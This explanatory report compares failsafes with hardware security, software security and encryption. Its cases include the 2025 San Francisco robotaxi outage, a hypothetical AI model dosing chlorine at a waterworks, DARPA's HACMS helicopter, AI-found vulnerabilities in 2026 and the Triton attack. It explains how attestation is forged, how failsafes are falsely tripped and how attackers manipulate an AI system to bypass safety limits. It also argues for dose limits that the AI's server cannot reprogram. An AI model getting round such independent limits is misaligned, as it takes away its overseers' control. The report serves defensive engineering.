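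### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage* (2025) reports. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos showed several robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

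Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended the service that evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles in an earthquake or a fire.

The cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and many of these requests arrived close together. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's explanation that the resulting backlog sometimes delayed responses and added to the congestion.

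Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 20 a minute. A car that asks for help alone waits half a minute, but if 300 cars ask at once, the last one waits 15 minutes, possibly at a junction.

Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law and policy, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff might therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In Fortune's report, Koopman described the incident as an "operational management failure" and said the cars' own software did not appear to have failed.

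Waymo later said it would update its fleet's software to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars then send staff fewer requests, backlogs will be less likely, but staff will have fewer chances to correct a bad decision. The update is an improvement only if the cars can decide safely by themselves.

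### Why a stopped car is not always safe

Cruise's robotaxi moved after a collision when it should have stayed put, while many of the Waymo cars that stopped at dark junctions could probably have kept going. Fixing one of these problems can easily cause the other. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to pull over quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. A sensible rule would be to stay put after a possible collision, even if this delays traffic, and to keep moving at a dark junction when the way is clear. But the car must be able to tell the two situations apart, which Cruise's software failed to do.

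The decision is easier for Auto GCAS than it was for Cruise's software. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and the trigger depends on physical quantities such as height and speed. Cruise's software had to determine what the car had hit and where that person was, using sensors that could barely detect her.

The aircraft's recovery is also brief. In the example, it takes about six and a half seconds, ends in open sky and would be much the same over any terrain. A stopped car can remain in the road for hours, and the risk depends on whether it stopped in a parking space, at a junction or outside a fire station. Like a reactor that has shut down but still needs cooling, the car may need further help before it is safe.

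A city's robotaxis can also all need help at once, because they can meet the same power cut, use the same phone network and wait for the same remote staff. The power cut in San Francisco was a common-cause failure of this kind, even though it didn't break any of the cars. Two F-16s are unlikely to need a recovery at the same moment, and neither needs help from the other or from the ground.

Tests of individual cars cannot reveal this problem. A company also needs to test how its fleet behaves when many cars request help at once, and when none of them can reach the remote staff. It should plan staffing for peak demand rather than for an average day, and give each car a fallback that works without a reply from staff, such as moving to the kerb if the route is clear.

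### Rules on fallback

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. Manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety and must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

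UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but in a treaty notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the main regulation. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027, and it will fail if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It also won't bind the United States, which is not a party to the 1958 agreement it falls under. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA welcomes the rules but describes them as the beginning of a framework, not the final validation of the technology.

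The drafters use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate than "minimal risk condition" because a stopped car can still be dangerous. But the April 2026 draft left a gap in reporting, according to an SAE comment summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Manufacturers had to report when a vehicle failed to reach this condition, but not when it reached the condition in an unsafe place or when a conflict with other road users occurred on the way.

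On a strict reading, this could leave out both of the San Francisco cases. Cruise's robotaxi eventually stopped, but dragged a pedestrian first, and Waymo's cars stopped where they blocked traffic. Other rules might still require a report, for example if somebody was injured. But if regulators count only failures to stop, they will miss some of the most important evidence about whether stopping is safe.

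Some national and state laws provide for people outside the car to intervene. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human technical supervisor who can switch off the driving system remotely or approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes. A California law that took effect in July 2026 allows emergency officials to tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. This could keep cars away from a fire, but any that have already stopped there and lost their connection may not receive the instruction.

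Since 2022, the European Union has let manufacturers sell driverless vehicles for certain uses, with a cap of 1,500 registrations of each type a year, according to EUR-Lex, its online database of laws. The cap limits how many vehicles a single defect could affect. But it applies across the whole Union, so a company could put all 1,500 in one city, about 50% more than Waymo had in San Francisco during the power cut.

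## How does a failsafe compare with hardware security, software security and encryption?

The San Francisco robotaxis caused trouble because they met situations their designers had not prepared for, not because someone attacked them. Engineers use protections other than failsafes against people who steal data, alter software or take over machines. Hardware security checks that a computer is running the right software, software security limits what each program can do, and encryption keeps data secret and can reveal whether someone has changed it.

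A waterworks can show how these protections differ from a failsafe. Suppose a town disinfects river water with chlorine, and an AI model sets the dose. Every five minutes the model receives readings from sensors in the river and sends a dose to the controller that runs the chlorine pump. Too little chlorine lets harmful microbes survive, and far too much makes the water unsafe to drink. An outside company supplies the model as a file. The model runs on a server that also collects weather forecasts from the internet.

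### Hardware security

Software can't reliably check itself for tampering, because an attacker who alters the software can also alter the check. Secure boot solves this by starting the check in hardware. When the computer starts, a program built permanently into the chip checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system has loaded.

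Each check relies on a digital signature. The developer runs the file through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The computer recalculates the fingerprint and uses a matching public key to check the signature against it. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches.

The waterworks can extend this check to the model file. If an attacker alters the file so that the model sets low doses whenever the river is high, the signature won't match and the server won't load the model. This works even if the altered model would pass every ordinary test, because the check examines the file rather than the model's behaviour.

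However, a signature shows only who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the supplier signs a bad model by mistake, or a thief signs one with the supplier's key, the check passes. Old versions with known faults also have valid signatures, so the server needs a record of the oldest version it may accept. The server also checks the file only when loading it, so it won't detect if someone later alters the model in memory.

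A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects software while it runs. It isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and encrypts what it stores in the main memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that it should protect the code and data even from an attacker who can change all the other software on the machine. This would be useful if the waterworks rented a server in a data centre, because the data centre's staff should not be able to read the model or interfere with its calculations.

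The waterworks can't inspect the rented server, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. The processor takes a fingerprint of the protected software and signs it with a key that should never leave the chip. The waterworks checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the fingerprint is the one it expects. It sends its sensor readings only after both checks pass, and the supplier also waits until then to send the key that unlocks the model.

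Chuang and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status, which let them sign false statements about what a machine was running. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips while running programs with no protection, and extracted secret keys from a protected environment on an AMD processor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack came weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap.

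Intel and AMD do not consider physical attacks to be among the threats their products should withstand, and SC Media reports that neither plans a fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. Some users are instead starting to check that a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors in known locations.

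These attacks matter most to people who use a trusted execution environment because they don't trust whoever houses the server. A waterworks with its own locked server room loses little, but one that rents a server has to trust the data centre. It would also keep sending its data without noticing the attack, because a forged attestation looks the same as a real one.

### Software security

An attacker doesn't need to alter a program that already contains a mistake they can exploit. For example, the waterworks' forecast program could be genuine and correctly signed, but an attacker could still take control of it by sending it a malformed weather report. Software security aims to prevent such mistakes and to limit the damage from those that remain.

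Isolation limits the damage by dividing a system into compartments and controlling what passes between them. If the forecast program has its own compartment, an attacker who takes it over can send the model false forecasts but can't change the model or send orders to the pump.

The same idea applies to whole networks. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that plants push data out to an AI system without giving the system lasting access to the control network. A model that sets doses has to send something back, so the waterworks could allow only a single number through.

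A common mistake in C programs is to read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use, and attackers exploit this to run their own instructions. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A well-known example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls every other program's access to memory and hardware, so a mistake in it can break the isolation between programs throughout the system. *seL4*, the original paper on the proof, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, a language close to the processor's own instructions. The seL4 project says its proofs rule out several classes of error, including writing past the end of a block of memory.

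The seL4 proofs depend on assumptions, which the developers list in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work, and nobody must have tampered with it. About 1,200 lines of start-up code and 340 lines of assembler on ARM processors must also be correct. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing channels, in which the time a program takes reveals information. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause problems than an error in the proof.

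### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested these methods on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional attackers broke into the helicopter's original software within an hour.

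The engineers then installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. They rewrote important programs in a memory-safe language. They also built a precise model of the whole system, used software to check its key properties, and used the model to generate the code that links the programs.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then gave them access to the compartment that ran the camera, as if they had already broken into it, but they couldn't reach the rest of the system. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board.

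The test was demanding because the attackers had the design documents and the source code. Even so, DARPA's claim that mathematics "guaranteed" the result is stronger than the engineers' own account. Cofer and colleagues report that the attackers found no exploitable flaws in the parts of the aircraft the team had rebuilt. The attackers' final report called the aircraft resilient against "most forms of attack". The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, which the team accepted because the mission computer separated it from the outside world.

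The HACMS design also did not stop harmful orders from authorised users. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user could issue any command, including one that would crash the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to restrict a military user in advance. They also accepted that there was no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over an authorised user's identity.

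At the waterworks, the AI model is an authorised user, so even a control system with no security flaws would carry out the model's order for six times the normal dose.

The aircraft therefore still needed failsafes. An attacker can always jam a radio link, so the engineers required the aircraft to switch to a preset behaviour if it lost contact with the ground. The helicopter also carried a safety pilot who could disconnect the autonomous system during tests. Researchers have since combined the two approaches more closely. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), for example, adds seL4 and runtime monitors to existing drones.

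### Encryption

Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the right key can read. People mostly use it for data in storage and in transit. Protecting data while a computer is using it is harder.

The waterworks has to protect the model's stored weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without paying the supplier, or study it to find river conditions that it gets wrong. If the supplier encrypts the file containing the weights, a thief who copies it from the disk can't use it without the key.

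But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the running server may be able to copy them from memory. A signature check can't prevent this, because copying the weights doesn't change them. A trusted execution environment should prevent it, unless the intruder can physically attack the machine.

Data in transit needs protection from being changed as well as from being read. Suppose a sensor reports that the river's cloudiness is 40 units, and an attacker wants the model to receive a lower number. With some kinds of encryption, the attacker can change a message without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption protects against this by adding a tag, which the sensor calculates from the encrypted message and a secret key. The receiver calculates the tag again and discards the message if the tags don't match.

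A common length for the tag is 128 bits. An attacker who guesses at random therefore has this chance of success:

1 ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

No one can claim a failure rate close to this for a failsafe. Even the highest safety integrity level for chemical plants allows one failure in 100,000 demands. However, the figure for the tag covers only guessing, and it holds only if the key is secret and the software is correct.

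A valid tag doesn't show that a reading is new or true. An attacker could record a genuine message in dry weather and send it again during a storm, so the sensor should number its messages and the receiver should reject old ones. If algae covers the sensor and makes it report 4 when the true value is 40, the tag will still match and the model will receive the wrong number.

Attackers often get round encryption instead of breaking it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a demonstration in which attackers got into the unprotected version of the HACMS quadcopter through its camera and replaced the encryption keys that protected its radio link. The encryption still worked, but it now protected the attackers' commands, and they flew the quadcopter back to their own base.

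Encryption software can also contain mistakes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an AI model found a critical flaw in WolfSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw could have let an attacker forge certificates, which are used to verify the identity of an online service. VentureBeat describes a similar flaw in another library, Botan, and notes that such flaws are in the code, not in the underlying mathematics.

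AI may eventually threaten the mathematics behind encryption too. In December 2026, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The officials added that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic said its own results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*.

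The companies have withheld some details, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discoveries are. The US National Security Agency wants organisations to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which should resist both quantum computers and ordinary ones. But Anthropic's results concern structured lattices, mathematical structures that several post-quantum methods use. Organisations may therefore want systems that let them replace an encryption method easily.

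The agency also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. This matters little for the waterworks' sensor readings, which are out of date within hours, but more for the model's weights and the plant's network diagrams, which CISA and its partners describe as having lasting value to attackers.

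### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that it can't read. As a simple example, suppose the waterworks wants a server to add 7 and 12 without learning either number. It adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 250 to the second, and sends 107 and 262. The server returns their sum, 369. The waterworks subtracts 350, the sum of its two secrets, and gets 19.

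This trick works only for addition. A neural network also needs multiplication and other operations, which require a much more complex kind of encryption. The encrypted numbers are far larger than the originals. Each operation also adds a small error, and the server has to clean up these errors before they make the result wrong.

All this slows the calculation by an amount that varies, but for neural networks it is commonly a factor of thousands or more. If the factor were 10,000, a small dosing model that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take 100 seconds, which is acceptable if the plant adjusts the dose every five minutes. A language model that normally writes ten words a second would need about 17 minutes for each word. Homomorphic encryption may therefore suit a few small models, but it is far from practical for large ones.

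Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show that the server did the right calculation. Someone who controls the server could add 50 to the encrypted result, and the waterworks would decrypt a wrong dose without noticing. Detecting this requires a separate proof of the calculation, which takes more computation.

### What a dose limit adds

Suppose all these protections work, but a storm fills the river with brown water unlike anything in the model's training data. The model misjudges the water and orders 9 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The model file is genuine, the sensor readings are accurate, and every program has stayed within its permissions, so none of the security measures would stop the order.

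A failsafe can block an excessive chlorine dose with a simple rule. On an ordinary day, substances in the river water use up about 1 mg of chlorine per litre. Another 0.5 mg must remain to keep the water safe on its way to customers, so the normal dose is 1.5 mg. The engineers set the pump's controller to accept doses from 1 to 4 mg. When the model orders 9 mg, the controller delivers 4 mg and sounds an alarm. It would do the same if the order came from an attacker who had taken over the server.

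The limit doesn't block a harmful dose within its range. Suppose the storm water uses up 3 mg per litre, so the right dose is 3.5 mg. If the model sets its usual dose of 1.5 mg, the water uses up all of it and nothing remains to kill microbes. On an ordinary day, a dose of 4 mg would leave 3 mg in the water, six times the target. A faulty model might set such doses occasionally, but an attacker who knew the limits could do so every day.

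To catch these errors, the waterworks needs a second failsafe that measures the chlorine left in the treated water. It works whether the error comes from the model, a dirty sensor or an attacker, but the waterworks has to hold the water in a tank until the measurement is complete.

Neither failsafe does anything about stolen weights. A thief can copy the model without changing the dose or the chlorine in the tank.

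Where engineers put the limit also matters. If they store it as a setting on the AI's server, an attacker who controls the server can raise it from 4 mg to 100 mg. CISA and its partners warn that attackers may manipulate an AI system to bypass safety measures.

A small pump is a useful backstop, because no software can make it deliver more than its maximum, but the controller also has to adjust the chlorine limit to the flow of water. Suppose the plant treats a million litres an hour and buys a pump that can deliver at most 4 kg of chlorine an hour, or 4 mg per litre. If demand for water halves overnight, the same pump can deliver 8 mg per litre.

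### The protections compared

| | Hardware security | Software security | Encryption | Failsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Is this the approved software, on genuine hardware? | Can a program do more than its permissions allow? | Can someone without the key read or change the data? | Is the system about to cause harm, whatever the reason? |
| Failure assumed | Someone alters the software or controls the rest of the machine | A program contains a mistake, or an attacker takes it over | Someone intercepts or copies the data | A part breaks, or the AI makes a bad decision |
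| Behaviour on failure | The computer does not load the software, or the user withholds data and keys | The system blocks the action or confines the damage to one compartment | The receiver discards altered data, and stolen data stays unreadable | The system moves to a safe state or a fallback |
| Kind of proof available | Mathematics for the signature, but trust in the chip and in whoever can touch it | Mathematical proof for small programs, testing and mock attacks for the rest | Strong mathematical arguments that rest on unproven assumptions | Failure rates and tests, plus proofs where engineers can predict the physics |
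| Harm left uncovered | A genuine model that makes mistakes | A harmful order from an authorised user | False readings from a genuine sensor, and stolen keys | Stolen data, and harm within the limits |

Security proofs concern rules that people can state exactly, such as which program may write to which part of memory. Engineers could also prove that the waterworks' controller never delivers more than 4 mg per litre. But they can't prove in the same way that 4 mg is the right limit, because that depends on the river and the people who drink the water.

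The security measures also tend to respond to a problem by refusing something. If the waterworks rejects a model because its signature is wrong, it has no model to run, and if it rejects readings because their tags don't match, it has no readings. The river keeps flowing, so the plant needs a fallback, such as a fixed dose. Security measures can therefore cause a failsafe to be needed more often.

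### AI-found vulnerabilities in 2026

For many years, software contained more flaws than anyone had time to find. Companies relied on fixing each flaw soon after it was discovered, and hoped that attackers had not found it first. In 2026, AI models made finding flaws much faster.

In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

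Patching was much slower than discovery. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by the same date, and 97 of those flaws, or about 6%, had confirmed patches. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because many maintainers had known about the flaws for only a few weeks. But anyone can search open-source code for flaws, and attackers can exploit them before they are patched.

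Anthropic also has a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful, and the model's results vary between programs. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead developer on daniel.haxx.se, reports that the model found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability and about 20 other bugs in curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data. This suggests that careful work on software still makes it more secure.

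Expert review doesn't remove every flaw, though. For decades, experts had examined OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, the finders' own account, reports that three of the flaws their AI system found dated from 1998 to 2000.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been made public in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The danger lies in the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair. The increase doesn't mean that software had become twice as dangerous, because many of the flaws had been there for years and a known flaw is easier to fix.

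The longer staff take to patch flaws, the longer attackers have a way in. Suppose the waterworks' server has 12 serious flaws a year, evenly spaced, and the staff take three weeks to patch each one. Attackers have a known way in on 252 days of the year. If the number of flaws doubles to 24, a new one appears about every 15 days, before the staff have patched the previous one, so the server is never fully patched. Patching each of the 24 flaws in three days would cut the exposure to 72 days a year.

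US officials have considered a similar change for federal agencies, from an average of three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. But hurried patches can cause failures, and a waterworks can't test a patch on its only chlorine pump while that pump is treating the town's water. Hendrix and Faler describe a week of outages in November at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that the rush to patch was breaking things.

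The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a surge of updates. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also said that patching would not be enough and that suppliers should use memory-safe code and containment, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. He advised organisations to replace older equipment that can't receive updates or bring it back into support.

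NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. It recommends several layers of defence, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a plan for responding to incidents. It also advises keeping operational technology off the internet where possible.

Attackers don't need the most advanced models to take advantage of slow patching. Australia's signals intelligence agency has warned that cheap, publicly downloadable models can reproduce many of Mythos's discoveries, according to iTnews. In November, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quoted the UK National Cyber Security Centre's findings on recent attacks by AI agents. None of the weaknesses was new, but the agents exploited them faster and more persistently, at low cost.

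Isolation software can also have flaws. VentureBeat reports that Mythos found one in software that separates customers' programs on shared cloud servers. This strengthens the case for keeping such software small enough to verify, as the developers of seL4 did.

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage in the long term, because they will be able to fix flaws before releasing their software. Anthropic accepts that attackers could benefit first. Water treatment plants may keep the same equipment for decades, so they could remain exposed long after new software has become more secure.

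The events of 2026 therefore weaken the case for relying on patches, but not for isolation or memory-safe code. They also make it riskier to run a failsafe on the same server as the AI, because one unpatched flaw could disable both. If the waterworks' dose limit is in a separate controller that the server can't reprogram, an attacker who takes over the server still can't raise the dose above 4 mg per litre.

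## When do failsafes and security conflict?

Moving the waterworks' dose limit to a separate controller improves both safety and security. Other measures improve one but weaken the other. For example, an electric lock that opens when the power fails suits a fire exit but not a vault.

Safety and security can conflict when a security measure blocks a safety action, an attacker misuses a failsafe, or a secure response itself causes harm.

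### Security measures that block a safety action

Suppose engineers at the waterworks can stop the chlorine pump remotely. The pump's controller accepts a stop command only if it comes with a valid certificate, a signed file that links a key to a person or machine until an expiry date. This keeps strangers from stopping the pump. But if the certificate expires at midnight and the model starts setting doses too high at 1 a.m., the controller will reject the engineers' command too. A lost key or a locked account would have the same effect.

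Large companies sometimes let certificates expire. In December 2018, millions of customers of the British mobile network O2 lost their data service for most of a day. The network's supplier, Ericsson, blamed an expired certificate in its software. An expired certificate can lead to a common-cause failure, because every machine that depends on it may stop working at once.

Even a login that usually works can make a failsafe much less reliable. Suppose an emergency stop fails once in 1,000 demands. If the operator has to log in first, and one login in 50 fails under pressure, the stop will fail on about 21 in 1,000 demands. That failure rate is within the range for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

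### Attackers who trigger the failsafe

Without the login, anyone who reached the network could stop the pump. An attacker who wants to cut off a town's water only has to trigger the failsafe. This can be easier than defeating it, because engineers design failsafes to act even when it's unclear whether there is a danger. In many chemical plants, for example, cutting one cable is enough to close a valve.

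Suppose the waterworks holds back its treated water whenever the chlorine reading is outside the safe range, and staff need two hours to test the water and restart. An attacker who can falsify the reading four times a day can stop the supply for eight hours a day without making any water unsafe. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco similarly stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars did not move until someone removed the cones.

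False trips can also make a worse attack possible. Staff who have restarted a plant 20 times for no apparent reason may disconnect the failsafe, and the attacker can then cause real harm.

A runtime monitor gives attackers another target. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Furrer (2025) warns that the extra hardware and software create new ways for the system to fail and for attackers to get in. He considers intervention the riskiest step, because an automatic decision acts directly on the physical world. He gives the example of a system that takes over a ship's steering to avoid a collision. An attacker who could make that system detect a false obstacle could choose when the ship turned.

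Designers can make false trips harder to cause by requiring two out of three sensors to agree, although this helps little if the attacker can falsify two sensors as easily as one. They can also authenticate the sensors' messages, but then they must decide what the controller does when a message fails the check. If it trips, an attacker can stop the plant by corrupting any message, and if it ignores the message, an attacker can hide a real danger. A reasonable compromise is to rely on the last good reading for a fixed time and then trip. The river changes over hours, so the waterworks might allow ten minutes, while a car could allow only a fraction of a second. Designers of a remote shutdown for an AI system face the same tradeoff, because making the command harder to abuse can also make it harder to give.

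### Security responses that cause harm

Some security devices destroy their secrets to keep a thief from getting them. FIPS 140-3 is the standard that the US and Canadian governments use for cryptographic modules, which store keys and encrypt data. It defines four security levels. At Level 3 and above, a hardware module with a removable cover must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens the cover. At Level 4, the module must also shut down or erase those keys if the temperature or voltage leaves its normal range, because attackers can use extreme conditions to extract secrets from a chip.

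This makes sense for a bank's payment keys, since the bank can keep a copy elsewhere. But suppose a module at the waterworks holds the keys that the pump's controller uses to check that doses are genuine. If a technician opened the wrong cover, or the heating failed on a freezing night, the module would erase the keys to protect them. The controller would then reject every new dose, even though nobody was attacking the plant and the river was still flowing.

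Erasing a key is also harder to reverse than most failsafe actions. Staff can reopen a valve in seconds, but they can restore a key only if another copy exists. A spare module in the same cabinet might erase its keys on the same cold night. The waterworks therefore needs a fallback that works without a key, such as a fixed dose set on the pump. If the two people who hold the backup key need five hours to reach the site and restore it, the fixed dose must stay safe for at least that long as the river water changes.

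A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers the cryptographic module but not the equipment around it, so a plant's engineers have to work out what would stop working if each key were lost.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Their malware, later known as Triton, targeted the plant's safety instrumented system, which handles emergency shutdowns. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes it as the first attack designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant ran in an unsafe condition.

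Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that the attackers were in the company's network by May. On 2 June the malware accidentally shut down one safety controller, which halted the refinery for a week. Specialists from Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, tested it at the plant and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, according to E&E News. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, the plant restarted, and the attackers kept their access for another two months.

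On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers started an emergency shutdown. The control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the investigators looked beyond the controllers and found the malware. The plant was shut down for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue, but it was not physically damaged.

Idaho National Laboratory explains that the controllers shut down because they failed a check that compared the program code in their duplicate processors. The failsafe therefore worked, because it brought the plant to a safe state when the code did not match. The shutdown also exposed the intruders.

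However, the FBI attributes the disagreement to bugs in the malware. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the attack, had "moderate confidence" that the attackers shut the plant down by mistake while developing the ability to cause physical damage (The Washington Times, 2017). A US indictment similarly alleges that the conspirators wanted the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). No court has tested this allegation.

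The trip is some reassurance, but the attackers' access is a bigger concern. The FBI's notice describes complete remote control of the safety system, and E&E News reports that the attackers had also breached the plant's ordinary control system. They could potentially have created a dangerous condition and then prevented the safety system from responding. The controllers detected a faulty change to their software, but they might not have detected one without bugs. A manager who counted the trip as a successful test of the failsafe would therefore overestimate the protection it provides.

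The shutdown in June was a missed warning. An unexplained trip may be a sign of an intruder, so security staff should help to investigate it before the plant restarts. Idaho National Laboratory identified 41 signs of the attack from before the August shutdown, and judged that staff had a better chance of noticing 14 of them. The laboratory compiled this list with hindsight, though, and staff would have had to pick those signs out from everything else on the network.

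Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that older versions were still in use.

### Why independence fails under attack

Safety engineers often multiply probabilities. If two layers of protection each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together on this share of demands:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

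An attacker who knows a flaw that both layers share can defeat both every time, however rarely the layers fail by accident.

Attacks can dominate the risk even if they are rare. Suppose one demand in 10,000 comes from an attacker who knows the shared flaw. The overall probability that both layers fail is then:

(9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) + (1/10,000 × 1) ≈ 1/9,900

This is about 100 times worse than the original figure, and buying more reliable parts would hardly improve it. The one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the rate of attacks the way they would measure a valve's failure rate. The rate of attacks depends on who wants to harm the plant and how easy the plant is to attack.

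The usual calculation also assumes that faults and demands occur independently. A channel that is out of action for a few days a year will probably be working when the pressure rises. But attackers can disable the channel first and then raise the pressure. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers had access to both systems they would have needed to do this. Attackers can also learn from their mistakes. After the August shutdown, according to the FBI, the Petro Rabigh attackers got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

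Using two different designs helps, but less than the multiplication suggests. If a skilled team needs two months to defeat each layer, it needs four months to defeat both. The second layer doubles the work instead of dividing the risk by 1,000. The extra two months may still be valuable because defenders have longer to notice the intrusion.

A safety layer gives more protection if attackers can't reach it over a network. A spring-loaded relief valve, for example, has no software to alter, so it should work about as reliably when a remote attacker causes the excess pressure as when an accident does. It gives less protection against someone inside the plant, who could jam it by hand.

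### Locks and links in nuclear weapons

The designers of nuclear weapons have to prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse. Weaver, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, describes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* how engineers there approach what they call the "Always/Never" problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never at any other time.

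In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. One of them had four safety mechanisms, but the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three. Only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a detonation. A designer who treated the four mechanisms as independent would have greatly overestimated the protection. Some weapons of that period also relied on sensors for acceleration or air pressure, which might not distinguish an accidental drop from an intended one.

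A 1968 US standard set a limit of one in a million on the probability that a weapon would detonate in an accident before it received an arming signal. Weaver explains that there had been too few accidents to measure such a small probability. Sandia engineers tested components and found that fire could melt circuit boards and create new electrical connections, and that an impact could force switches closed. They therefore based the design on parts whose behaviour in an accident they could predict.

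In the resulting design, a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that detonate the weapon. A strong link is a mechanical switch that controls what passes through the barrier. It stays in its safe position if an accident destroys it, and it responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is an easily broken part inside the barrier, and the weapon can't detonate without it. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an unofficial website, heat or force breaks the weak link before breaching the barrier, so the weapon can no longer detonate by the time the barrier fails.

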